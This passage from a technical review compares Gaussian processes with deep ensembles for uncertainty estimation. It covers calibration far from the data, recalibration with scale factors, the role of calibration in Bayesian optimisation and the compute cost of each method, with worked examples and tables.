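One experiment kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with the members' average predicted variance, which leaves out the spread between their predictions. The NLL hardly changed on Artnetviews and QM9, so the ensemble's gains there came from the greater accuracy of the averaged predictions, with almost no contribution from disagreement between members.

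The QM9 ensemble's error bars were also badly scaled. A constant error bar of the right width would have given an NLL of about 0.15 instead of 0.80. Gaussian error bars three times too wide would produce a gap of that size and a calibration error of about 0.6, which matches the table. If that is the cause, multiplying the error bars by about one third could lower the NLL by about 0.65 nats, roughly twenty times the improvement from the four extra networks. The QM9 ensemble therefore seems to have been strongly underconfident, while the PEMS ensemble was strongly overconfident, even though both had variance heads and members that agreed closely.

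#### Why the members agree

For predictions at the nodes of a graph, Vieira and colleagues derive a limit on disagreement. The mixing of features between neighbours tends to make a graph network's predictions similar at linked nodes. One can measure the remaining variation by adding up, over all links, the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. This sum is the Dirichlet energy. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, then

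$$V \le \frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $V$ is the variance between members, summed over all nodes, and $\rho$ is an upper bound on the average energy of their predictions. $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any function that fits the labels. $\lambda$ depends only on the graph and the positions of the labels, and it is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

If three nodes are in a row and the end nodes are labelled 0 and 1, the smoothest fit puts 0.5 in the middle and has an energy of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. If the members' average energy is at most 0.7, it exceeds this minimum by at most 0.2. Since $\lambda=2$ for this graph, the variance at the middle node is at most $0.2/2=0.1$. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, $\lambda$ falls to 0.098, and the same excess of 0.2 allows a total variance of up to 2.04, or an average of 0.23 per unlabelled node.

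The members can therefore disagree more far from labels, but only if their predictions vary more than the labels require, and smoothing reduces that variation. The theorem doesn't apply to QM9, where each molecule is a whole graph with one output. It also doesn't describe training, so it can't fully explain the results on PEMS. On that dataset, a single Bayesian graph network, which samples its weights from a distribution, had an NLL of 1.32, far better than the ensemble's.

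### Forces between atoms

*Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (Annevelink and Viswanathan, 2023) found that an ensemble was better calibrated than a GP on molten lithium. The networks predicted the forces on 250 atoms, as a fast substitute for quantum mechanical calculations. The ensemble had a smaller miscalibration area (the area between the coverage curve and the ideal line) than the GP or a method based on distances to the training data. The GP was systematically underconfident.

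The ensemble had two advantages in this comparison. First, Annevelink and Viswanathan rescaled its spread with a factor fitted by NLL on validation data, whereas the GP got its scale from its own NLL training. Second, the GP was sparse, meaning it summarised the data with a limited number of representative points, and its inputs were the internal features of a trained network. Van der Lende and colleagues note that a sparse GP with too few of these points can behave as if it underfits, which would fit the wide error bars here. The study is good evidence for a rescaled ensemble over an add-on to a single network that takes little compute, but it provides little evidence about an exact GP with a kernel designed for atoms.

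### What happens far from the data

Most common GP kernels are stationary, meaning they depend only on the distance between two inputs. After a single exact observation, a squared exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of 47% of the prior value half a length scale away, 80% at one length scale and 99% at two. With more observations, the standard deviation returns to the prior value farther from the data.

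Annevelink and Viswanathan suggest that their GP's uncertainties covered a narrower range than the distance-based method's partly because the GP's plateau at the prior level, while the distance-based ones keep growing.

Many GPs have a separate length scale for each input, and an input that had little effect in the training data can get a very long one. If that length scale is 100 and the input shifts by 10, the standard deviation reaches only 10% of its prior value. An engineer could change a condition that never varied in the training runs and get almost no warning.

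Networks have no prior variance to return to far from the data. A network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear, so its prediction eventually follows a straight line in any direction away from the data. The ensemble's spread then depends on how much its members' slopes differ.

Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, where the true function is $y=x$. A GP with a length scale of 1 and an output scale of 1 predicts roughly 0 ± 1 (one standard deviation) at $x=5$. Five networks with slopes of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 predict 5 ± 0.35. Whether either error bar is good depends on what the function does beyond the data:

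| True function beyond $x=1$ | True value at $x=5$ | GP's error, in its standard deviations | Ensemble's error, in its standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

In the second case, all five networks make nearly the same mistake, so the spread of their predictions doesn't reflect the error. The GP does badly in the first case because its prior gives values near 5 very low probability. A wide error bar can still be miscalibrated, although the GP's worst miss here is much less extreme than the ensemble's.

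#### When very wide networks become a GP

The two methods are mathematically linked. Van der Lende and colleagues note that as a network's width grows without limit, it approaches a GP whose kernel depends on the architecture. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh found that an ensemble of such networks is also a GP, but its variance is generally not the posterior variance that Bayesian conditioning would give.

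The reason is that two kernels are involved. Before training, each network is a random function $f_0$ with kernel $K$. Training then changes it according to a second kernel $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a correction at one input alters the output at another. For squared-error training that fits the data exactly, a very wide network ends at

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + a^\top\big(\mathbf{y}-f_0(X)\big), \qquad a=\Theta^{-1}\theta_*$$

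where $f_0(X)$ lists the starting outputs at the training inputs and $\theta_*$ lists the tangent kernel's values between $x$ and those inputs. Only $f_0$ differs between members, and it averages zero. The ensemble's mean is therefore $a^\top\mathbf{y}$, the same as the mean of a GP with kernel $\Theta$. The two variances are

$$v_{\text{ensemble}} = K(x,x)-2a^\top k_*+a^\top K a, \qquad v_{\text{GP}} = \Theta(x,x)-\theta_*^\top\Theta^{-1}\theta_*$$

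These are easy to compute with one training point. Suppose the starting kernel is 1 at zero distance and 0.8 between the training input and a nearby test input, and the tangent kernel is 2 and 1.3, respectively. Then $a=0.65$. The last column is for a test input so unrelated to the training input that both kernels are zero between them.

| | Mean, nearby input | Standard deviation, nearby input | Standard deviation, unrelated input |
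|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ensemble | $0.65y$ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GP with the tangent kernel | $0.65y$ | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| GP with the starting kernel | $0.80y$ | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The ensemble makes the same predictions as the GP with the tangent kernel, but its error bars are narrower, by a factor of 1.74 nearby and 1.41 at the unrelated input. Because the factors differ, rescaling by a constant can't make the error bars match everywhere. It can if training changes only the last layer, since the two kernels are then proportional. Real ensembles have finite networks and often use variance heads and early stopping, so the infinite-width limit is at best a guide to their behaviour. Still, one can't assume an ensemble has a GP's error bars just because its members are wide.

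### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

The clearest contrast far from the data comes from classification. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated points in a plane from two classes that differ in their typical distance from the centre, then trained raw models, including a neural network ensemble and a GP classifier, on 250 to 10,000 of them. All the methods were reasonably well calibrated near the bulk of the data, at distances up to about 20 or 30.

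They then tested the models at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. The ensemble's uncertainty about the class probability was close to zero in both ranges, however many points it was trained on. The GP's uncertainty was higher, and in the tails of the data its predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

Higher uncertainty did not always mean better calibration. On one of the two datasets, the networks' confident probabilities in the tails almost exactly matched the true ones, while the GP's were too close to 50%. A GP's uncertainty far from the data depends on its kernel's output scale, which is estimated from the training data. As the training set grew, the fitted scale fell, and so did the uncertainty. When both classes had identical distributions, the GP no longer gave high uncertainty far from the data, possibly because the fitted scale was very small when there was no difference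 between the classes to learn.

For regression, van der Lende and colleagues corrupted the protein features in five ways, such as adding noise or setting values to zero, at increasing severity, without retraining or recalibrating the models. The ensemble's AUCE stayed near 0.11 throughout. The deep GP had the highest AUCE and got much worse. The deep sigma point process also got worse but still had the lowest AUCE at most severity levels.

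The paper's abstract describes the ensemble as more robust, which is true in the sense that its calibration changed less, but its calibration was not better. The ensemble may have been stable only because it had learned very little from its inputs, in which case corrupting them would barely change its predictions or error bars. These results are also weak evidence about ordinary GPs, because in a deep GP corrupted features pass through several layers before they reach the output.

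Graph networks in an ensemble still disagreed little on unfamiliar inputs. Vieira and colleagues tested them on two datasets designed so that the test nodes differed from the training nodes. Errors grew, but the ensemble still assigned the actual outcomes less than 3% more likelihood than a single network did.

Hybrids can lose the GP's advantage as well. Gruich and colleagues checked whether the variance of their network-based GP was higher for molecules with unfamiliar core structures. In a random pair of one unfamiliar and one familiar molecule, an uninformative variance would be higher for the unfamiliar one 50% of the time. The hybrid's variance was higher for the unfamiliar one 54% of the time on CDK2 and only 41% on BACE. When a molecule is far from its neighbours, this GP returns to the network's own uncertainty, which was lower for unfamiliar molecules on BACE.

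Engineers have largely left this question untested. Nemani and colleagues observe that designers seldom evaluate the uncertainty estimates of a finished GP surrogate, probably because they use the surrogate only within fixed design bounds. Predictions of equipment failure more often involve operating conditions absent from the training data, and mistakes in them can have worse consequences. Their tutorial therefore uses a GP, an ensemble and two other methods to predict the life of batteries and turbofan engines.

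### Why a scale factor may not transfer

A scale factor is fitted to the ratio of error to predicted uncertainty on the calibration set. If new inputs come from a different distribution, that ratio may be different, and the factor can make calibration worse.

The earlier five-member ensemble, with no noise, variance heads or shared error, has error bars twice as wide as they should be. If this is how it behaves on familiar inputs, with a squared error of 1 and a spread of 4, the right scaling factor for the bars is 0.5. If the spread rises to 9 on unfamiliar inputs and the members also share an error of 3.7, the squared error there is about 16.

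In the table, the same factor is applied to this ensemble and to a GP whose kernel is too rough. The GP's error bars are twice as wide as they should be between data points, but far from the data its prior standard deviation happens to be correct. The coverage figures assume Gaussian errors.

| Model and inputs | Actual RMSE | Raw standard deviation | After scaling by 0.5 | Raw 90% coverage | Coverage after scaling |
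|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, familiar | 1 | 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Ensemble, unfamiliar | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GP, familiar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| GP, unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 59% |

On familiar inputs, recalibration improves each model's NLL by 0.32 nats. On unfamiliar inputs, it worsens the ensemble's NLL by 1.97 nats and the GP's by 0.81. The ensemble was already somewhat overconfident on these inputs, and recalibration made its error bars 2.7 times too narrow. The recalibration factor also shrinks the GP's prior variance, so the GP loses the wide error bars that are its main advantage far from the data.

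The ensemble's reversal also occurs in practice. Busk and colleagues' molecular ensembles needed opposite corrections on two datasets, and the blood pressure study showed a similar reversal.

The lithium study is a counterexample. Annevelink and Viswanathan applied the factor from their validation data to configurations sampled later, and the ensemble's miscalibration area was smaller on the new configurations than on the validation data. Its largest error bars were still somewhat too narrow. Both sets came from simulations of the same liquid at the same temperature, so the shift was probably mild for most configurations. There is too little evidence to say how large a shift can be before a factor stops working, or whether that limit is higher for GPs or for ensembles.

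A few labelled points from the new region are often enough to check. If the standardised errors there are Gaussian, 20 points determine the local factor to within about 16%. That is enough to detect error bars that are 2.7 times too narrow, but not to distinguish a factor of 1.0 from one of 1.1. If the local factor clearly differs from the one for familiar inputs, a single factor for both regions will be wrong in at least one of them.

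## Does recalibration help when data are few and chosen one at a time?

Bayesian optimisation searches for the lowest or highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or computing to evaluate, such as a neural network's test error as a function of its training settings. At each step, a program fits a surrogate to all the results. A rule called an acquisition function uses the surrogate's means and error bars to choose the next input, and the program evaluates the function there and adds the result to the data. A search may end after 30 or 100 evaluations, so there are few points for recalibration, and they are not a random sample.

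Researchers score a search by its regret, the gap between the best value found so far and the true minimum. Final regret is the gap after the last step. Total regret is the sum of the gaps over all steps, so finding good values early lowers it.

The upper-confidence-bound rule shows how recalibration can change the search. When the goal is a low value, the rule picks the input with the highest score

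$$-\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the search favours uncertain inputs. Multiplying every standard deviation by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $s^2$. Another common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new value would beat the best so far, counting failures as zero. Here are both scores for two candidate inputs, with $\beta=1$ and a best value so far of 1.2:

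| | Mean | Standard deviation | Confidence bound, raw | Confidence bound, $s=0.5$ | Expected improvement, raw | Expected improvement, $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Input B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the raw error bars, both rules choose B, which has the worse mean but whose value might turn out to be very low. When the bars are halved, both choose A. This is why Yang and Yee warn that an uncalibrated ensemble may explore more than its user intended. But if A and B had the same error bar, the choice would depend only on their means, so rescaling the bars could not change it.

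### Better calibration without better searches

Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested how much calibration matters. They used 128 synthetic functions with one to ten inputs, each with 20 random seeds, and 6 machine learning tuning problems, each with 100 seeds. Every search began with 10 random points and then took 90 steps.

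The surrogates included a GP with a squared exponential kernel, refitted by marginal likelihood at every step, and an ensemble of ten networks trained on squared error. They also included random forests and two Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. Foldager and colleagues ran each surrogate with the two rules above and with Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the model and picks its minimum as the next point to evaluate.

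They measured calibration on 5,000 random test points, as the average squared gap between nominal and observed shares of outcomes below 20 quantiles. They also repeated the tuning searches with the surrogate recalibrated at every step. For that they used leave-one-out predictions and the quantile remapping of Kuleshov and colleagues. These are the tuning results, averaged over the three acquisition rules:

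| Surrogate | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated | Final regret, raw | Final regret, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.0142 | 0.0149 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0365 | 0.0418 | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |
| Random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0112 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 |
| Small Bayesian network | 0.1030 | 0.0937 | 0.0204 | 0.0383 |
| Larger Bayesian network | 0.1087 | 0.1071 | 0.0157 | 0.0157 |

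On the six tuning problems, the GP was much better calibrated than the ensemble, yet the ensemble found better settings under all three rules. Both beat random search, which left a regret of about 0.015. On the synthetic functions, the GP had both a lower calibration error (0.015 compared with 0.028) and a lower final regret (0.035 compared with 0.044). Six tuning problems are a small sample, however many seeds each one gets.

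Recalibration made both the GP and the ensemble worse calibrated, and it raised total regret for all five surrogates. The small Bayesian network's final regret nearly doubled even though its calibration improved.

#### Correlation and model type

Across all the tuning searches, calibration error and total regret had a correlation of 0.42, which seems to support the usual advice to calibrate, but most of that correlation came from differences between types of model. The Bayesian networks raised the correlation because they were both badly calibrated and bad at searching, often no better than random.

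When Foldager and colleagues controlled for model type, the correlation on the tuning problems changed from positive to −0.24 ($p=0.026$), so within a model type the better-calibrated searches did slightly worse. On the synthetic functions it fell from 0.28 to −0.06 ($p=0.19$). Their abstract describes the association as disappearing, which matches only the synthetic result. The negative correlation on the tuning problems deserves little weight, though, because a regression that also controlled for the problem found only weak effects, most of them not statistically significant.

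#### Multiplying the error bars

A correlation can't show the effect of changing a model's calibration, so Foldager and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by a constant between 0.0001 and 100 throughout the search. They used expected improvement and 40 seeds per tuning problem.

Every model was best calibrated with a constant above 1, so all of them had been somewhat overconfident. But the constant that gave the best calibration didn't give the lowest regret. Widening the error bars raised regret quickly for every model except the larger Bayesian network, although the GP's regret fell slightly before it rose. Narrowing them did less harm, and it lowered regret for the random forests.

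Foldager and colleagues point out that this experiment changes calibration and exploration together. A wider error bar may be better calibrated, but it also makes the search explore more, and the best amount of exploration depends on the problem. With 90 steps and a fairly simple function, a search may do very well even if it explores less than its true uncertainty would justify.

### What twenty points can show

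Foldager and colleagues attribute the failure of recalibration mainly to small samples. Suppose a model is perfect. Each outcome then falls below the model's $p$ quantile with probability $p$, so the number that do so among $N$ independent points follows a binomial distribution. The observed share has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

With 20 points, the fraction of outcomes that fall below a perfect model's median has a standard deviation of 0.11. About one time in four, at least 13 of the 20 will fall on the same side of that median. If 13 fall below it, quantile remapping relabels the median as the 65% quantile, which makes the perfect model's calibration worse.

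A single scale factor uses the same points much more efficiently. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate of $s^2$ has a relative variance of $2/N$. A relative error of $\delta$ in $s^2$ raises the NLL by about $\delta^2/4$, so the expected increase is about $1/(2N)$ nats per point. The table gives the exact increase and the calibration error that remains after each correction due to chance alone, measured on Foldager and colleagues' scale.

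| Independent calibration points | Standard deviation of observed share at the median | Calibration error after remapping | Calibration error after one factor | NLL cost of one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.0015 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Scaling all the error bars by one fitted factor leaves about an eleventh of the calibration error that remapping leaves, so remapping would need about 220 points to match a factor fitted to 20. With 20 points, fitting a factor improves calibration on average if the raw error bars are wrong by more than about 17%. Remapping can also move the median of each prediction. With 20 points, chance typically shifts it by 0.28 of the predicted standard deviation. This moves uncertain predictions more than confident ones, which can change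 the order in which the search visits inputs.

The factor's advantage depends on the distribution of the errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where 10% of points had much larger errors, the loss from fitting the factor is roughly eight times higher, or about 0.2 nats with 20 points.

#### Sample size is only part of the problem

The same arithmetic suggests that small samples can't fully explain the tuning results. Recalibrating on $N$ independent random points would leave a calibration error of about $1/(6N)$, however poorly calibrated the model was before. This error averages 0.004 as a search grows from 10 points to 99, far below the raw errors of both the GP and the ensemble. If small samples were the only problem, recalibration should have helped both a lot.

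Instead, it left calibration errors of 0.0149 and 0.0418, as expected from about 11 and 4 independent points. This is probably because a search clusters its points around promising inputs. Prediction errors there are related to each other and may not resemble those elsewhere, just as leave-one-out errors were misleading for closely paired points. Clustering also affects the raw models. When Foldager and colleagues chose all the points at random, the GP's calibration error on the tuning problems was 0.0055 instead of 0.0142, and the ensemble's was 0.0093 instead of 0.0365.

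Random test points may also not be the right standard for judging calibration. A search needs good error bars mainly at inputs that could be the minimum, and a model could be well calibrated there and badly calibrated elsewhere. Foldager and colleagues call for calibration measures better suited to optimisation.

### The case for recalibrating

The leave-one-out procedure came from Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), who reached the opposite conclusion in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*. They argue that overconfident error bars stop a search from exploring. Their clearest example is the Forrester function, which has one input. The search starts from three points, all outside the region between 0.6 and 0.9 that contains the minimum. An ordinary GP is overconfident in that region, so the search stays at a poorer minimum near 0.2. Recalibration widens the GP's error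 bars, and the search then explores the region and finds the true minimum.

They compared ordinary and recalibrated GPs on standard test functions, with five runs of each. These are the average lowest values found:

| Function | Inputs | Ordinary GP | Recalibrated GP | Runs in which recalibration did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1 | −0.99 | −4.98 | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley | 2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4 of 5 |
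| Alpine | 10 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 3 of 5 |

On seven further tasks, recalibration did better in 23 of 35 runs. It was ahead in four of five runs on each of four tasks, in three of five on each of two, and in one of five on a function with many sharp edges. When used to tune an image classifier, recalibration found a lower error in about half as many steps on the CIFAR-10 dataset but did not help on the SVHN dataset.

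Five runs per function is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win at least four of the five runs 38% of the time. The comparison with other remedies is mixed. On the Forrester function, a GP fitted to transformed outputs beat the recalibrated GP, reaching −6.02 in every run. This suggests that improving the model may sometimes help more than widening the error bars.

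#### Why the two studies disagree

The number of starting points probably explains part of the disagreement. Deshpande and Kuleshov varied it on the Forrester function and measured the area under the curve of the best value found so far, where lower is better:

| Starting points | Ordinary GP | Recalibrated GP | Runs in which recalibration did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.281 | 4 of 5 |
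| 4 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 2 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 2 of 5 |

The benefit had disappeared by 10 points, where all of Foldager and colleagues' searches began. Recalibration helps most when it has the least data because a GP fitted to three points can be wildly overconfident. For example, maximum likelihood gives zero variance when the observations are equal. Fitting a scale factor to three independent points with Gaussian errors loses 0.82 nats because so few points determine it poorly, but leaving error bars four times too narrow loses 6.1 nats, so even a crude correction is worth having when the error bars are that far off.

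The methods also differ, because Deshpande and Kuleshov's implementation adjusts only the standard deviation and, unlike full remapping, can't shift the predicted means. They tested only GPs, so their results don't show whether recalibration would help a search that uses a deep ensemble.

#### Guarantees for points that are not random

In the final version of this work, Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024) dropped the assumption of independent data. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* corrects each quantile after every new outcome. If too many outcomes have fallen below the stated quantile, the method lowers it, and if too few have, it raises it. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$, the share of outcomes below the $p$ quantile differs from $p$ by at most

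$$\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}$$

With $\eta=1$, the bound is 0.10 after 20 steps and 0.02 after 100, for any sequence of points, even one an adversary picks. But the guarantee covers only the average over the points already visited. With a very large $\eta$, the method could satisfy it by alternating between infinitely high and infinitely low quantiles, which would be useless for choosing an input. Because searches are short in practice, the 2024 version still uses leave-one-out predictions as a heuristic, and it reports the same results on the test functions.

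The paper also proves that a calibrated model rarely underestimates its losses by much. In the long run, the actual loss is at least $r$ times the predicted loss no more than $1/r$ of the time. But this holds even for a model that makes the same calibrated prediction everywhere, like the climatological weather forecaster, and such a model cannot guide a search.

A companion paper by Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, adds a guarantee that recalibration won't make predictions much worse on a proper scoring rule. Its bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $T$ is the number of steps. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 100 steps, this expression is 0.32 before multiplying by a further constant, so the guarantee is weak for a search of ordinary length.

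The conformal method in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) often improved coverage at the chosen inputs "without harming sample-efficiency", which is a weaker claim than finding the optimum faster. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) lets the correction vary between regions. This addresses the clustering problem but leaves fewer points for estimating each correction.

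### Adjusting one number during the search

If few points can support only a simple correction, adjusting a single number should work better than remapping. Li and Luo (2026) tested such a method in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*. They divide the GP's noise variance by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which gives each observation less weight and widens the error bars on the function. Unlike multiplying the error bars by a scale factor, this also changes the mean.

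They set $\alpha$ from the errors the GP made in predicting each new result before seeing it:

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{average stated variance}+\text{noise variance}}{\text{average stated variance}+\text{average squared error}}}\right\}$$

For example, if the stated variance and the noise variance are both 0.5 and the squared errors average 3.5, then $\alpha=\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$ and the noise variance doubles. If the GP were calibrated, the squared errors would average 1, the sum of the two variances, and $\alpha$ would be 0.82. The method therefore widens the error bars a little even when they are already right, though less as the stated variance shrinks. Because $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

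Li and Luo compared the adjusted GP with an ordinary GP on 61 very noisy test problems, averaging five seeds per problem. With expected improvement and Gaussian noise, the adjusted GP had lower final regret on 39 problems and higher on 17. Across four kinds of noise and three acquisition rules, it won more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve combinations, tied in one and did worse in two. Results were mixed under one kind of heavy-tailed noise, where a few extreme errors can dominate the average.

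The benefit also depended on how much the acquisition rule already explored. In a search for strongly magnetic alloys, the adjustment raised the best reading after 30 steps from 6.21 to 7.26 with expected improvement, but lowered it from 7.44 to 6.77 with a rule that gives more weight to large improvements. This fits Foldager and colleagues' finding that slightly widening the GP's uncertainty helped, but widening it further quickly hurt.

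There is much less evidence about ensembles. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) used a related model, a network that gets its error bars by randomly switching off units, and corrected them with the two-parameter formula $a\sigma+b$. Batches with better-calibrated error bars gave better circuits, but this correlation does not test whether recalibration helps. Foldager and colleagues multiplied their ensembles' error bars by constants fixed in advance. Neither they nor Deshpande and Kuleshov fitted a single scale factor to an ensemble's errors during a search, although the arithmetic above favours doing so over remapping.

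### Which surrogate finds better answers

Recent comparisons of GPs with neural surrogates suggest that the quality of the mean prediction often matters more than calibration. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) compared four GP methods with eleven neural ones on nine tasks, with 20 seeds each. The searches could use approximate evaluations, which took fewer resources, as well as accurate ones. The neural methods trained one network on the approximate data and a second to correct the first, so they were not deep ensembles.

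| Task | Final regret, standard GP | Final regret, best neural surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Branin function, helpful cheap data | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Branin function, less helpful cheap data | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| Porous organic materials | 6.55 | 0.41 |
| Hydration energy (FreeSolv) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Solar cell efficiency (HOPV) | 3.09 | 1.89 |

The GP clearly beat the neural methods on the Branin function, which is smooth and has two inputs, but lost on most of the molecular and materials tasks. Comparing one GP with the best of eleven neural methods favours the neural methods, but the other GP methods also did badly on the molecular tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the kernel, which assumes the same smoothness everywhere and so causes the GP to rank promising candidates wrongly. Ignoring the GP's error bars hardly changed its regret on the porous materials, as one would expect if its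 mean predictions were at fault.

On all nine tasks, the better-calibrated surrogates tended to have higher regret, with correlations from −0.88 to −0.08. These correlations compare different types of model, as Foldager and colleagues' pooled correlation did, so they provide little evidence about the effect of recalibrating any one model. They show that a well-calibrated surrogate can still do poorly at finding the best candidate.

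The uncertainty estimates still mattered on some tasks. Using one neural surrogate's uncertainty to explore the porous materials raised its regret from 0.88 to 6.13. But on FreeSolv and another molecular task, all eleven neural surrogates did better with Thompson sampling than with a search that ignored uncertainty.

The GP remains hard to beat on engineering problems. *BOCoDe* (2026), a benchmark that changed only the surrogate, found the GP tied for best under all three search methods and random forests consistently worst. A neural model pretrained on tabular data matched the GP under two of the three. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, recommends neural and ensemble surrogates mainly for inputs such as spectra and images or where past data are plentiful. It advises calibrating their uncertainty and warns that they can overfit small datasets.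 Past data would help with both problems, and a laboratory could set some aside for calibration before the search begins.

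## What does each method cost to train, tune and recalibrate?

The compute needed to fit an exact Gaussian process (GP) grows with the cube of the number of training points, while the compute needed to train a deep ensemble grows roughly in proportion to that number. The GP therefore takes less compute on small datasets and the ensemble takes less on large ones. Recalibration takes seconds for either model, but recalibrating an ensemble also requires holding out data that it could have trained on.

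### Where the costs come from

Fitting the kernel settings takes many steps, and each step needs the inverse and the determinant of the $n \times n$ matrix $K+\sigma_n^2 I$. The standard way to get both is a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose and takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. Doubling the data multiplies the time by eight and the memory for the matrix's $n^2$ entries by four.

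Training a network takes about six operations per weight per data point on each pass, with no comparisons between points, so doubling the data only doubles the time per pass. Training an ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation as training one, but the members can train at the same time on separate processors. One network can also predict several outputs, whereas a standard GP needs a separate fit for each.

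The missile network has about 101,000 weights. Here is one pass by such a network next to one GP factorisation:

| Training points | Operations, one GP factorisation | Memory for the GP's matrix | Operations, one pass by one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3×10⁵ | 80 kB | 6.1×10⁷ |
| 7,840 | 1.6×10¹¹ | 0.49 GB | 4.8×10⁹ |
| 100,000 | 3.3×10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 6.1×10¹⁰ |
| 10 million | 3.3×10²⁰ | 800 TB | 6.1×10¹² |

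Training a deep ensemble takes thousands of passes, while fitting a GP often takes a few hundred steps or fewer, so the GP stays competitive on larger datasets than you would expect from the table.

### The missile study's timings

Yang and Yee timed both methods on the same type of CPU. Tuning took 205,493 seconds for five GP models, a total that includes the final GP, and 6,944 seconds for 27 network designs. The last column assumes that each ensemble member or GP output runs on its own processor, and that each member or output takes the same time.

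| Model | Final training | Training and tuning | Final training, fully parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP, six outputs | 10.9 hours | 57.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 2 members | 2.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 4 members | 5.0 hours | 6.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 8 members | 9.7 hours | 11.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 members | 19.4 hours | 21.3 hours | 1.2 hours |

Counting only final training, the ensemble loses its time advantage at about nine members. Including tuning, it would keep that advantage until about 45 members, but the two tuning totals aren't comparable. The chosen network took 428 seconds during tuning and about 4,300 seconds in final training, so the tuning runs were probably much shorter. At full length, they would have taken about 70,000 seconds, still only a third of the GP's total.

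Much of the GP's training time comes from fitting a separate GP for each of the six outputs. A single GP for all six trained in 8,136 seconds, slightly less than the two-member ensemble's 8,640, but its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 50% higher than that of the six separate GPs.

The timings reflect the hardware as much as the method. The network made 13,000 passes in 1.2 hours, which implies that the CPU ran about 14 billion operations a second. At that rate, one factorisation of 1.6×10¹¹ operations takes 11 seconds, and a full fitting step, which also needs the inverse, takes 34 seconds. The GP's 10.9 hours would then cover about 190 steps for each output. A graphics processor (GPU) sustaining 5 trillion operations a second would finish the GP's fitting in about two minutes.

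The methods also differ in how much computation each prediction takes. Calculating one GP variance takes about $n^2$ operations, or 61 million for one missile coefficient, while one network needs about 0.2 million to predict all six coefficients. This difference matters to a designer who wants predictions for millions of flight conditions.

### When the data are few

In Bayesian optimisation, the ensemble usually needs more computation than the GP. With 100 points, 200 GP fitting steps take about 2×10⁸ operations, while training ten networks with 10,000 weights each for 1,000 passes takes 6×10¹⁰, or 300 times as many. Adding a point to the GP takes even less computation if the kernel settings stay fixed. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) reports that updating an exact GP takes order $t^2$ operations at step $t$, and order $T^3$ over a whole search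 of $T$ steps.

At the missile study's rate, the ensemble accounts for about four seconds of each step. That is negligible if every evaluation is an hour-long simulation, but not if a researcher repeats a search thousands of times to compare surrogates.

### GPs on large datasets

Most large-scale GPs replace the full kernel matrix with an approximation built from $r$ representative inputs, called inducing points or landmarks. This reduces each step to about $nr^2$ operations. With 100,000 points and 1,000 landmarks, that is 10¹¹ operations, fewer than the missile GP's factorisation requires.

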